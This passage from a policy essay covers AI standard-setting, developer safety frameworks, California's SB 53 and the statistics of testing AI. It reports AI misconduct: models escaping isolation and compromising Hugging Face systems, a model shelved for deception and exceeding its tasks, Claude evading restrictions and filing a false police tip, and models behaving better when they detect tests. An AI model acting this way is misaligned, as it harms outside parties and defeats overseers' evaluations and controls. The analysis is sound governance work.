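Defenders of the present system argue first that setting standards requires technical knowledge. The European Commission argues that turning legal requirements into specifications takes people who know the industry, and the hiring example supports this. Someone who has built recruitment software knows that a provider can improve its ratio by leaving filtered applicants out of the count, which few members of parliament would think of. But that engineer may also work for a company that benefits from the omission, which is a reason to involve both insiders and critics in writing the standards.

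The next argument concerns international trade. About 35% of CEN's standards and 81% of CENELEC's are direct adoptions of ISO and IEC texts, according to the two bodies' 2023 figures. A company can then test a product once and sell it in many countries. This is a great advantage for plugs and batteries, but a smaller one for AI standards that protect fundamental rights, because countries disagree about those rights and a text that suits all of them may require very little. International committees are also harder for civil society to join. A consumer representative who followed JTC 21 said that taking part at ISO as well would require double the resources.

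CEN and CENELEC open each draft harmonised standard to comment from all interested parties, through the national bodies, before it has any legal effect. After citation, governments and Parliament can object. Most private rules get less review than this. But the effort to catch up on missed deadlines has weakened this review. CEN and CENELEC have allowed drafts to skip the second vote. They also told JTC 21 to have small groups of already active experts finish six of the most delayed drafts, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The wider working groups would see the texts only for information and final comments. Some experts objected, and the chair drew up a plan to address their concerns.

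Critics also need to show that a public authority would do better. The ready alternative is the common specification, the Commission's own fallback. CEN and CENELEC (2025), whose work it would replace, want it kept for exceptional cases. Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), which has less at stake, agrees. Its *Common Specifications* adds that the drafting process needs clearer safeguards for transparency, inclusiveness and legitimacy. A specification that officials write behind closed doors would have more democratic authority than a JTC 21 standard, but the public might see no more of how it was written.

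Public rules can also be bad or short-lived. The Chinese government's standard for chatbots sets clear pass marks, some of which enforce censorship. Federal agencies issued the American four-fifths rule, and a change of administration put it at risk.

### Separating the test from the threshold

Much of the dispute would disappear if lawmakers chose the thresholds and committees wrote the tests. Public authorities already set such thresholds for the EU's border system, where a legal act limits face recognition errors, and for American crash tests. For hiring tools, a legislature could require a ratio of at least 0.80, and JTC 21 could specify which applicants to count, how many to test and how to report the uncertainty. This would leave the technical work to engineers, and voters who thought 0.80 too strict or too lenient could hold the legislature responsible.

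The division would be imperfect, because test methods also involve value judgements. A committee that left out the filtered applicants, for example, would weaken the requirement without changing the threshold. Lawmakers would therefore have to examine the method as well as set the threshold, and they would need civil society groups with enough money and access to warn them about such details.

The larger obstacle is that politicians had this chance and instead wrote "acceptable" and "appropriate" into the AI Act, probably in part because agreeing on a number for each use would have been slow and unpleasant. The October 2026 proposal doesn't reopen that choice. According to *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (The Brussels Times, 2026), it would cut the average time for writing a standard from six years to four, strengthen the duty to involve civil society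 and public authorities, and add transparency requirements. These changes would make it easier to see how a committee reached its decision, but the committee could still leave that decision to Birch.

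## The view that developers' own safety frameworks and codes should come first

Even four years would be too long for the most capable AI models. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, notes that OpenAI launched three models in September 2026 and had planned another for October. Some people therefore want the developers of such models to write the first rules, and standards committees to write theirs once practices have settled.

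Developers revise their own frameworks faster than standards bodies revise standards. SC 42 can spend years on a single amendment, while Anthropic issued five versions of its safety policy between February and July 2026.

Developers also have access to a model before it goes on sale, and some dangers arise at that stage. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, during internal tests of their hacking skills, its models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to attack it. A standard for finished products would not have covered those tests. But the incident also counts against relying on developers, because the controls that failed were OpenAI's own.

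Finally, rules that companies have tried out can later become standards or laws. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, reports that Anthropic published the first developer safety framework in September 2023 and 11 other companies followed. It describes these frameworks as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. California passed its law two years after the first framework, about half the time SC 42 took to produce ISO/IEC 42001.

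The developers don't ask to remain the only rule-makers. OpenAI wants governments to establish agreed safeguards now and strengthen them with experience, and its *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November) proposed a starting point for shared safety standards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) goes further and recommends that third parties eventually decide whether a developer's case for safety is adequate.

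### What a safety framework contains

In a safety framework, a developer names the dangers it considers most serious, sets a capability threshold for each, describes the safeguards a model needs once it crosses one, and appoints people to decide. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) works like this for biological weapons:

1. The company describes how someone could use a model to cause severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
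2. It sets two thresholds. A model is "High" if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological threat. It is "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or can make one with laboratory equipment and no human help.
3. Staff test a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, using the best available tools, because a determined attacker may get past the refusals. They treat the result as the least the model can do.
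4. If the model is High, staff report on the safeguards, such as monitoring users, and on how well these work.
5. A Safety Advisory Group, appointed by the company's leadership, makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate decides.

Crossing a capability threshold brings more requirements rather than a pass or a fail, just as aircraft software is put in a higher level when its failure would be more dangerous. But the aircraft software standard, DO-178C, lists the objectives for each level, while OpenAI's framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk and gives only an illustrative list of possible ones. A critical post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, concludes that the document "isn't much of a commitment" because it generally doesn't specify how sure the company must be that its safeguards work.

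### OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks compared

The table compares version 2 of OpenAI's framework (April 2025) with version 3.4 of Anthropic's (July 2026). OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). "Misaligned" AI acts against its developers' intentions.

| Clause | OpenAI | Anthropic |
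|---|---|---|
| Dangers with thresholds | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by misaligned AI; automated research |
| Highest threshold for AI research | A superhuman AI researcher, or progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months | AI that could replace all the company's researchers at competitive cost, or that doubles the pace of progress |
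| What happens there | Development halts until the company has specified adequate safeguards | The company carries out listed security and monitoring projects and publishes its reasoning; it must delay only in certain situations involving competitors |
| Evidence | Automated tests with warning scores set in advance, then judgement | A report every three to six months; the policy fixes no tests in advance |
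| Final decision | The chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse it | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer; the board and a separate trust must also approve if the case relies heavily on risks from rivals |
| Outside review | When the company thinks it warranted and feasible | Compulsory for the most capable models if the public report leaves out important information; a yearly check of procedure |
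| Careless rivals | The company may lower its safeguards, but must announce this and stay more protective than the rival | The company may count rivals' risks in its reasoning, but must explain how |
| Changes to the framework | The Safety Advisory Group advises and the leadership decides | The board approves them after consulting the trust |

As written, OpenAI's framework is stricter at the highest threshold, because it contains an order to stop. Anthropic's framework gives people outside management more chances to object, but it has no threshold for cyberattacks, which is surprising given how much trouble AI hacking caused in 2026.

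At both companies, the people who decide whether a model is safe enough also run the business that wants to sell it. Birch was in the same position when it chose the criterion for its ranking tool.

### The EU code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, falls between a company framework and a formal standard. Independent experts wrote it after consulting developers, academics and civil society, and companies choose whether to sign. Until a harmonised standard exists, the AI Act lets developers use the code to show they meet their duties, although following it gives no presumption of conformity.

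A developer that signs the safety chapter of the EU code must write a framework for its most powerful models. It can't choose all the topics, but it can still say very little about the ones it must cover. In 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk. The code covers harmful manipulation, so the subject returned in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote for the code and for California's law. The section on manipulation describes the approach as exploratory and sets no thresholds.

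The code's commitment 8 is about who is responsible for risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses it and offers a detailed checklist. A developer must assign four responsibilities:

- Oversight goes to a supervisory body, such as a committee of the board.
- Ownership goes to executives who manage the risk, such as the head of research.
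- Support and monitoring goes to an executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run research or product development.
- Assurance goes to someone, such as the head of internal audit, who tells the supervisory body whether the arrangements work.

The developer must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy attitude to risk. The separation is useful because a head of research who has promised to deliver a model by October has a reason to judge it safe.

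OpenAI's public documents only partly explain who is responsible for what. Under its Frontier Governance Framework, the board of OpenAI Ireland has oversight for EU purposes. For further detail, the company refers readers to its Preparedness Framework, under which the Safety Advisory Group advises and the chief executive decides. Neither document names anyone responsible for assurance. The Frontier Governance Framework is a public summary, so the European Commission may have received a fuller account.

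### What California's SB 53 requires

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have yearly revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. The framework must describe, among other things, the company's thresholds, safeguards, use of outside assessors and internal governance. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

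The framework must also describe how the developer incorporates national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices. The law doesn't require any particular standard, and a short description seems to be enough. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework mentions ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework in a single sentence, among the things that inform its approach. It doesn't list the clauses OpenAI follows or claim a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001. The company is much more specific about information security and reports certification under ISO 27001, which an outsider can check with the certifier.

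SB 53 gives a company's promises legal force, but the company decides which promises to put in the legal document. OpenAI (2026) explains that the Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond the law. Only that framework requires the company to halt development at the Critical threshold. The Frontier Governance Framework instead commits the company not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. California could probably enforce that commitment more easily than the requirement to halt. Anthropic likewise keeps its SB 53 compliance documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy.

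SB 53 is stricter than the Preparedness Framework in how it defines catastrophic risk. Its threshold is a single incident that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the framework's is thousands of deaths.

### Three tests in 2026

OpenAI's requirement to halt development was first tested in August. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, said the company could not rule out that its coming model Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI was slowing Astra's release, a weaker step than halting development. The framework doesn't make clear whether development must stop when a model may have crossed the threshold.

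On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the threshold, and it launched GPT-6 Astra that month with stronger safeguards. OpenAI said these included stricter isolation and monitoring of everything the model did during internal work. According to Constantin, the new monitoring required about 20% extra computing. The framework therefore changed what the company did, at some expense. But OpenAI also wrote the safeguards that allowed it to go ahead, within four weeks of raising the alarm, and no outside body had to approve them.

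The second test was more impressive. On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and tended to go beyond the task without checking back. OpenAI gave up a planned product in a very competitive market, and no authority appears to have ordered it to.

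It's harder to establish which written rule the model failed, and Ray's article doesn't mention one. The Preparedness Framework lists "sufficiently minimal" signs of deception as one of several grounds on which OpenAI may argue that a model is safe, but doesn't specify how much deception is too much. OpenAI also has an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use. OpenAI's leadership and board could enforce these rules. California could have sued if OpenAI had released the model in breach of its published framework, but the state would have had to show that the risk was unacceptable under a document that leaves this judgement to OpenAI. Birch had the same freedom and passed its own tool, whereas OpenAI failed its model.

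The third test involved Anthropic's Claude models. In October, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including US government sites. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction. Anthropic considered the effects minimal but cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations.

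In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, which marked it as spam. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police called the two months Anthropic took to detect and report the incident "unacceptable".

Anthropic's own policy was of little use to the police. It covers catastrophic risks, and its regular reports describe how models tend to behave, but it sets no deadline for notifying outsiders affected by a model. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that injures someone, but a false tip is very unlikely to qualify. So the police apparently had no written rule to invoke, and nobody could have enforced one. By contrast, American medical device makers have a legal deadline for reporting serious injuries.

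A standard could fill this gap without settling hard questions about what AI can do. It could require developers to keep records of what their agents do on outside systems, review them at fixed intervals, and notify anyone affected within a set number of days. NIST's planned work on agent identity and records would help with the record-keeping.

The EU has stronger powers. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the European Commission has asked both companies how many incidents occurred, where they affected the EU and what has changed since. He also describes an open letter in which three civil society groups call on the Commission to follow up with evaluations, fines or removal from the market if necessary. The groups point out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations.

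### When a company rewrites its own rule

A company that finds its rule inconvenient can change it. Both companies have revised theirs, and both have given reasons.

| Date | Change | The company's reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic extended the interval between full rounds of tests from three months to six | The shorter interval led to rushed tests |
| April 2025 | OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion and allowed itself to lower safeguards if a rival had weaker ones | Persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm; a careless rival limits how much OpenAI's safeguards can achieve |
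| May 2025 | Anthropic no longer required its "ASL-3" security measures to stop sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, so they hardly affect the risk |
| February 2026 | Anthropic dropped its promise to keep risks acceptable whatever its rivals did | If careful developers pause alone, careless ones set the pace |
| July 2026 | Anthropic decided that its threshold for AI research is not met if overall progress is steady, even if AI makes it much faster than it would otherwise be | The threshold should detect progress that keeps accelerating |

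The reasons for the changes are mostly sensible. Anthropic (2026) admits that before the first change it had missed its three-month deadline by three days, and a better test every six months may well be more useful than a hurried one every three months. Some revisions also made the policy stricter. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave its trust the power to request an outside review.

The February 2026 change is the most serious. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. The new version separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that this broke promises many people had relied on in important decisions. GovAI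 replies that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments a company won't follow.

GovAI is right about honesty, but it concedes the critics' main point in its defence. If a company will keep a promise only while its rivals are careful, outsiders can't rely on that promise as they would on a standard. Anthropic also acknowledges that the situation it fears, pausing while careless rivals press on, has not yet arisen.

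Fortune (2025) reported similar criticism of OpenAI's rival clause. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the same revision as an improvement, with "stronger requirements" for minimising risk. The clause applies only if OpenAI confirms that the rival has released such a system and judges that lower safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, but the company makes that judgement itself.

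The timing of these changes matters as much as their content. Anthropic's change on insiders took effect eight days before it first applied those security measures to a model. Two weeks before the February 2026 rewrite, the company had reported that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for AI research. OpenAI announced its latest rewrite while it was deciding what to do about Astra. The timing doesn't prove bad faith, because a company learns most about a rule when it first has to apply it. But outsiders can't tell whether a company changed a rule because it was flawed or to avoid being bound by it.

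The developers of the eye-disease program IDx-DR committed to their thresholds before the trial, which avoided the suspicion that they had chosen them to fit the results. AI companies could do something similar by judging each model under the framework in force when its training began, unless a later version is stricter. SB 53 requires a developer to publish any material change to its framework, with reasons, within 30 days, but still allows it to weaken the framework.

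### Outside evaluators and the question of a licence

Outside evaluators could check whether a company follows the applicable version of its own framework, but they currently depend mostly on the company inviting them. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The arrangement includes rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. It could give outsiders far better evidence than they have had, but OpenAI set it up voluntarily.

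A licence would make evaluators answerable to the government as well as to the company that gives them access to its models. The government could refuse a licence to evaluators who lacked the necessary skills or independence, and withdraw it from those who approved models too easily. This would resemble accreditation for certifiers, except that working without a licence would be illegal. But few organisations can test the most capable models, and a slow licensing office could keep those organisations from working while new models came out every few weeks.

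In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic circulated a draft bill in the US Congress that would not require evaluators to have a licence. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main AI bill already before Congress. The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic called that wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

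The absence of a licence matters more because another clause in the draft would let the government block a model only by convincing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Few evaluators' findings would meet that test. If OpenAI had decided to release GPT-6.1 Astra after all, evidence that the model deceived people and exceeded its instructions would probably not have been enough to block the release.

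## Whether AI behaviour can be measured well enough to set thresholds

OpenAI shelved one of its own models because of "high levels of deception", but a court or a certifier would want a number it could trust. Supporters and opponents of thresholds disagree mostly about whether anyone can produce such numbers.

Testers can measure the ranking tool's behaviour well enough to set a threshold, since 4,000 old applications are enough to tell a ratio of 0.70 from one of 0.80. The doubts concern rare failures, and systems that write text or act on their own. Opponents also have a point that a bad threshold with legal force may be worse than none, because it protects every company that meets it.

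A test result can differ from a system's behaviour in use because of chance, because the test measures something other than what its name suggests, because conditions change afterwards, or because the system behaves differently during testing. Running more trials reduces only the effect of chance.

### How many trials it takes

Suppose a standard allows a chatbot to give dangerous advice in at most 1 in 1,000 conversations. A tester runs *n* independent conversations and sees no dangerous advice. If the true failure rate is *p*, the probability of that clean result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

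(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ *n* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

To show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, the tester therefore needs about 3,000 conversations without a failure. The last column of the table assumes that a person spends one minute judging each conversation and works 2,000 hours a year.

| Highest acceptable failure rate | Trials needed, with no failures | Time to judge them |
|---|---|---|
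| 1 in 100 | 300 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 50 hours |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 25 years |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 25,000 years |

The last row is the maximum rate that aviation allows for catastrophic failures, though aviation counts flight hours. Software can be tested faster than an aircraft because a tester can run thousands of copies at once. A thousand copies that each finished one conversation a second would get through 3 billion in about five weeks. But somebody would still have to write 3 billion realistic conversations and judge the answers, and a panel of language models judging them would make far more than one mistake per billion judgments.

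A limit of 1 in 1,000 is practical to test, but good systems can often fail the test. A chatbot with a true failure rate of 1 in 2,000, half the limit, would have at least one failure in 3,000 conversations about 78% of the time. A standard could address this by using a longer test and allowing a few failures. If one failure is allowed, the tester needs about 4,700 conversations to support the same claim.

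### When the trials do not resemble use

The formula assumes that the trials are independent and drawn at random from real use. Tests of chatbots rarely meet either condition.

The upper bound assumes that trials are independent. A tester might write 30 conversations and make 100 versions of each by changing names and dates. If the versions of a conversation tend to succeed or fail together, the tester has closer to 30 trials than 3,000, and the upper bound is about 10% instead of 0.1%.

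Leaving part of real use out of the test is worse, because a larger sample cannot correct it. Suppose the test is in English, but 1% of real conversations are in another language, and the chatbot gives dangerous advice in 20% of those. Its failure rate in use is then at least 0.2%, twice the limit, but a test of 3 million English conversations with no failures would suggest a rate below one in a million.

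Attackers invalidate the calculation because they look for inputs that make the system fail. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, even someone who only repeated ordinary requests would have a 63% chance of at least one failure in 1,000 tries, and a skilled attacker does much better. For misuse, a failure rate has little meaning unless the standard also specifies who attacks, with what tools and for how long.

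### What a benchmark score measures

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a method of scoring. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) distinguishes two things a score can be used to measure. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the exact questions in the benchmark, and generalised accuracy is how well it would do on all the similar questions somebody could have asked.

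The difference matters a great deal for a threshold. If a model answers *m* questions *k* times each, the standard error of its generalised accuracy is

√(*b* ÷ *m* + *w* ÷ (*m* × *k*))

Here *b* is the variance between questions, because some are harder than others, and *w* is the variance between attempts at the same question. For benchmark accuracy the first term disappears because the questions are fixed. If a model gets 80% right on 200 questions with ten attempts at each, and *b* is 0.10 and *w* is 0.06, the 95% margin is about 1.1 percentage points for benchmark accuracy and 4.5 points for generalised accuracy. With a pass mark of 77%, the model clearly passes on these questions, but the second margin is too wide to be confident that it would pass on others like them. A standard has to specify which kind of accuracy it means, and buyers nearly always care about generalised accuracy.

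NIST evaluated 22 leading language models on three common benchmarks. Some pairs of models differed significantly in accuracy on the benchmark questions but not in generalised accuracy, the estimated accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models. If a committee set a pass mark for "expert-level" questions, that label would be a poor guide to how hard the questions are for a model.

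Equal average scores can also hide different kinds of failure. On another benchmark, a group of models averaged about 83% on both a set of tasks about simple tables and a set about logical fallacies. But when a model was asked the same question repeatedly, it was more likely to be right once and wrong the next time on a fallacy question than on a table question. A hiring tool with that inconsistency might accept a rejected applicant who applied again with the same CV.

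*Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025), a broader review, gives more reason for doubt. Its 29 expert reviewers examined 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only about 16% of the papers used statistical tests to compare models, and about half of the concepts the papers defined, such as reasoning or harmlessness, have no agreed definition. Researchers can still use these benchmarks because they can dispute a score in a later paper, but a provider whose product fails has less room to argue. A benchmark therefore needs to be much better before a standard can rely on it.

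### The short life of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was supposed to be one of the good benchmarks. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes it as a set of 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model changes the code, and automatic tests check whether the change works. OpenAI published this version in August 2024 after people had screened the tasks, and scores on it became a standard part of announcements of new models.

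OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, but eighteen months later its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended a different benchmark. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the tasks were responsible, OpenAI examined the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, had tests that rejected working solutions. Models had also seen some of the problems and solutions in their training data, which can inflate their scores.

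Faulty tests lower the score of a model that writes good code, while leaked solutions raise the score of a model that has memorised them. If all 82 faulty tasks reject good code, a model that had never seen the answers could score at most about 84%.

If a legislature in early 2025 had required AI agents to score at least 85% on SWE-bench Verified before they could change hospital software, the surest way to qualify would have been to train on the answers. The rule would have shut a developer that carefully removed the tasks from its training data out of the market, but might have admitted one that had not. US agencies are supposed to review the standards they cite every three to five years, so the first review might not have come before 2028. An official who noticed the problem sooner would have had to either enforce a meaningless threshold or ignore the law.

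A lower pass mark would have avoided the ceiling but not the leaked answers. Changing the benchmark would not have solved the problem for long either. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), says that the replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, has 731 public tasks in several programming languages and that CAIS has also moved its public dashboard to it. OpenAI reports that the best models went from 23.3% to 80.3% on these tasks in eight months. A pass mark of 50% would have excluded every model at the start of that period, but the leading models would have passed easily by the end.

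The law in this example would have failed mainly because it cited a fixed, public list of tasks. It could have required a success rate on new tasks that an independent tester collects after the model is finished. The EU's border system similarly measures face recognition on the travellers who arrive.

### What "robustness" means in the AI Act

Even a test on fresh material measures a system only under the conditions at the time of the test. Alder's ranking tool shortlisted 30% of men and 24% of women, a ratio of 0.80. It would produce those rates if it shortlisted half of the applicants with previous experience and a tenth of those without, regardless of sex, and if half the men and 35% of the women had experience. If only 20% of the women had experience the next year, and the men's share stayed the same, the unchanged tool would shortlist 18% of the women and the ratio would fall to 0.60.

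The AI Act covers changes of this kind under "robustness". Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of robustness and to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) objects that Article 15 supplies no parameters, metrics or acceptable limits, and that by the Act's own account methods of measurement are still lacking. A technical report that Europe has adopted defines robustness as maintaining performance under any circumstances. No system can do that, so the definition is of little help to a provider deciding what to test.

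Tamponi and colleagues split robustness into two questions that a provider can answer. The first, "robustness of what", is which aspect of performance has to stay stable. A video filter for children should above all let nothing harmful through, even if it blocks some harmless videos, and a shop might accept false alarms from a system for spotting thieves. The second, "robustness to what", is which changes the system has to withstand. The answers depend on the use, the data and the type of model.

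Two studies tested medical image classifiers built on the same broad type of neural network. In one, researchers subjected a classifier that detects kidney cancer in tissue samples to six kinds of deliberate attack, each at three strengths. In the other, researchers trained a classifier to look for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays from a Chinese hospital, then tested it on American X-rays. Both studies measured how well the classifier separated sick from healthy under the original and changed conditions, but passing one test would reveal almost nothing about whether a classifier would pass the other.

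For the ranking tool, "robustness of what" could mean the ratio of women's to men's selection rates. "To what" might include a new mix of applicants, CVs written by chatbots, and hidden keywords that applicants add to raise their scores. A recruitment standard could list these changes and set how far the ratio may fall under each. Without such a standard, Birch could test its tool only against spelling mistakes and still call it robust under Article 15.

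Tamponi and colleagues propose a remedy similar to Bisconti and Galisai's layers of general and sectoral standards, with the addition of a repository of recommended tests, limits and benchmarks. The European standards bodies would run the repository, and providers could contribute methods and experience to it between official revisions. Tamponi and colleagues argue that the Commission already asked for something like the lower layer when it requested at least a range of technical options where a standard can't cover every purpose.

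The repository would keep guidance up to date much better than a standard that takes years to amend. But the new methods would be only informative until the standards bodies adopted them, so providers could ignore them, and those that used them would gain no presumption of conformity. Companies would also be suggesting the tests for their own products, so someone with no product to sell would need to check those tests.

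### Models that recognise tests

Engineers in every field deal with chance, poor benchmarks and changing conditions. Language models can also behave better because someone is testing them, a rarer problem that is now well documented.

Needham and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. Given a random example of each kind, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave the test the higher rating 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. Google has since replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with more capable models.

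A model's ability to spot a test matters if it changes how the model behaves. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, published an experiment in which they trained the model o3 not to take covert actions, such as lying to a user or hiding information. Covert actions fell from 13% of test cases to 0.4%. But the trained model also mentioned more often in its written reasoning that it was being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear outside tests, and the experiment can't show how much.

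Anthropic ran into the same difficulty with Claude Sonnet 4.5 that month. According to the system card, the report published with the model, Sonnet 4.5 remarked that it seemed to be in a test in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated audit. When researchers suppressed the internal patterns linked to this suspicion, misbehaviour increased somewhat. In early 2026 Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic's system card, the model often mentioned during early trials that it was being tested, so Apollo didn't expect to learn much about its alignment without a lot of further work.

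A model that behaves better when it recognises a test can meet a threshold that it would fail in use. Suppose a model recognises 90% of test conversations and never misbehaves in them, but misbehaves in 1% of the conversations it believes are real. In 3,000 test conversations it will misbehave about three times, a measured rate of 1 in 1,000. If it believes all of its real conversations are real, its rate in use will be 1 in 100, ten times as high. A larger sample would make the measured rate more precise but would not correct this error.

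In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise the official emissions test and run more cleanly during it. Governments kept their emissions limits, and the EU added tests on ordinary roads with equipment fitted to the car. The same approach should work for AI where there are records of real use and countable results, as with hiring. It is harder to apply to chatbots, partly because real conversations are private. A language model can also recognise a test without being programmed to, so investigators may have no code to find as they did at Volkswagen.

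Standards could still require testers to report how often a model mentions being tested, and to repeat part of the test with material taken from actual use. If the two sets of results differ widely, the tester should not certify the better one. A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so a low count is only weak evidence that the model didn't know it was being tested.

### Fixing the method, the uncertainty and an expiry date

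Supporters of thresholds can answer much of this well, because a standard doesn't need a perfect measurement. It can prescribe the method, require the tester to report the uncertainty, and set a date when the test expires unless somebody renews it.

A one-year expiry date would have forced a review of SWE-bench Verified in August 2025, six months before OpenAI abandoned it. A date alone would have been too slow for SWE-Bench Pro, so a standard should also name events that trigger a review, such as scores close to the maximum or evidence of leaked answers. Bisconti and Galisai want a similar rule, written in advance, for when a change to the system itself requires a new evaluation. Because full tests are expensive, they would separate what a provider can monitor continuously from what it tests periodically. They would also have providers publish a list of untested functions, with a schedule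 for testing them. In the English-only example, a buyer could have seen from that list that the other languages were untested.

If a test's new questions are harder than the old ones, the same pass mark becomes stricter. Exam boards deal with this by estimating how difficult each question is and adjusting the marks. The statistical models that NIST recommends also estimate difficulty, so a standards body could use them to keep a threshold equally strict from one set of questions to the next.

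Much of the guidance on method already exists, at least in draft. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (January 2026) invited comments on a document that covers choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results. The trade publication Executive Gov reports that the draft recommends giving confidence intervals or standard errors. In separate suggestions on agents that cheat in tests, NIST advises evaluators to read the transcripts, close loopholes in the tasks and state the rules clearly. It also suggests sharing transcripts and test settings so that others can check the conditions.

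In July NIST (2026) launched a programme that tests volunteered models on data it keeps private, which deals directly with leaked answers. Two weeks later it released a draft on designing tests for a particular use, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026). The draft's four-stage method starts from what an organisation needs to find out, and it would suit an employer that wants to test the ranking tool on its own applicants. Corporate Compliance Insights highlights the draft's warning about Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. That idea fairly describes what would have happened to SWE-bench Verified under the hospital law.

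Governments have also begun to agree on methods. A network of public AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union completed its first guidance on automated evaluations in July (AI Security Institute, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, 2026). The guidance, NAAIMES (2026), excludes attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of agents and the interpretation of results. Setting a threshold means interpreting results, so the members have agreed on how to run some of the easier tests but not on what counts as passing them.

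The latest addition is NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft published on 24 November and open for comment until 22 February. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", a term NIST now uses on its website.) Uplift is the extra ability that people gain from using a model, so the draft is about people as much as models. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological weapons depends on uplift.

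Researchers usually measure uplift by giving one group the model, leaving another without it and comparing how many people in each group complete a task. If 10% succeed without the model and 20% succeed with it, a trial needs about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Recruiting 400 people and supervising their work can take months, and by then the developer may have replaced the model.

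## What certification and audits against standards have achieved

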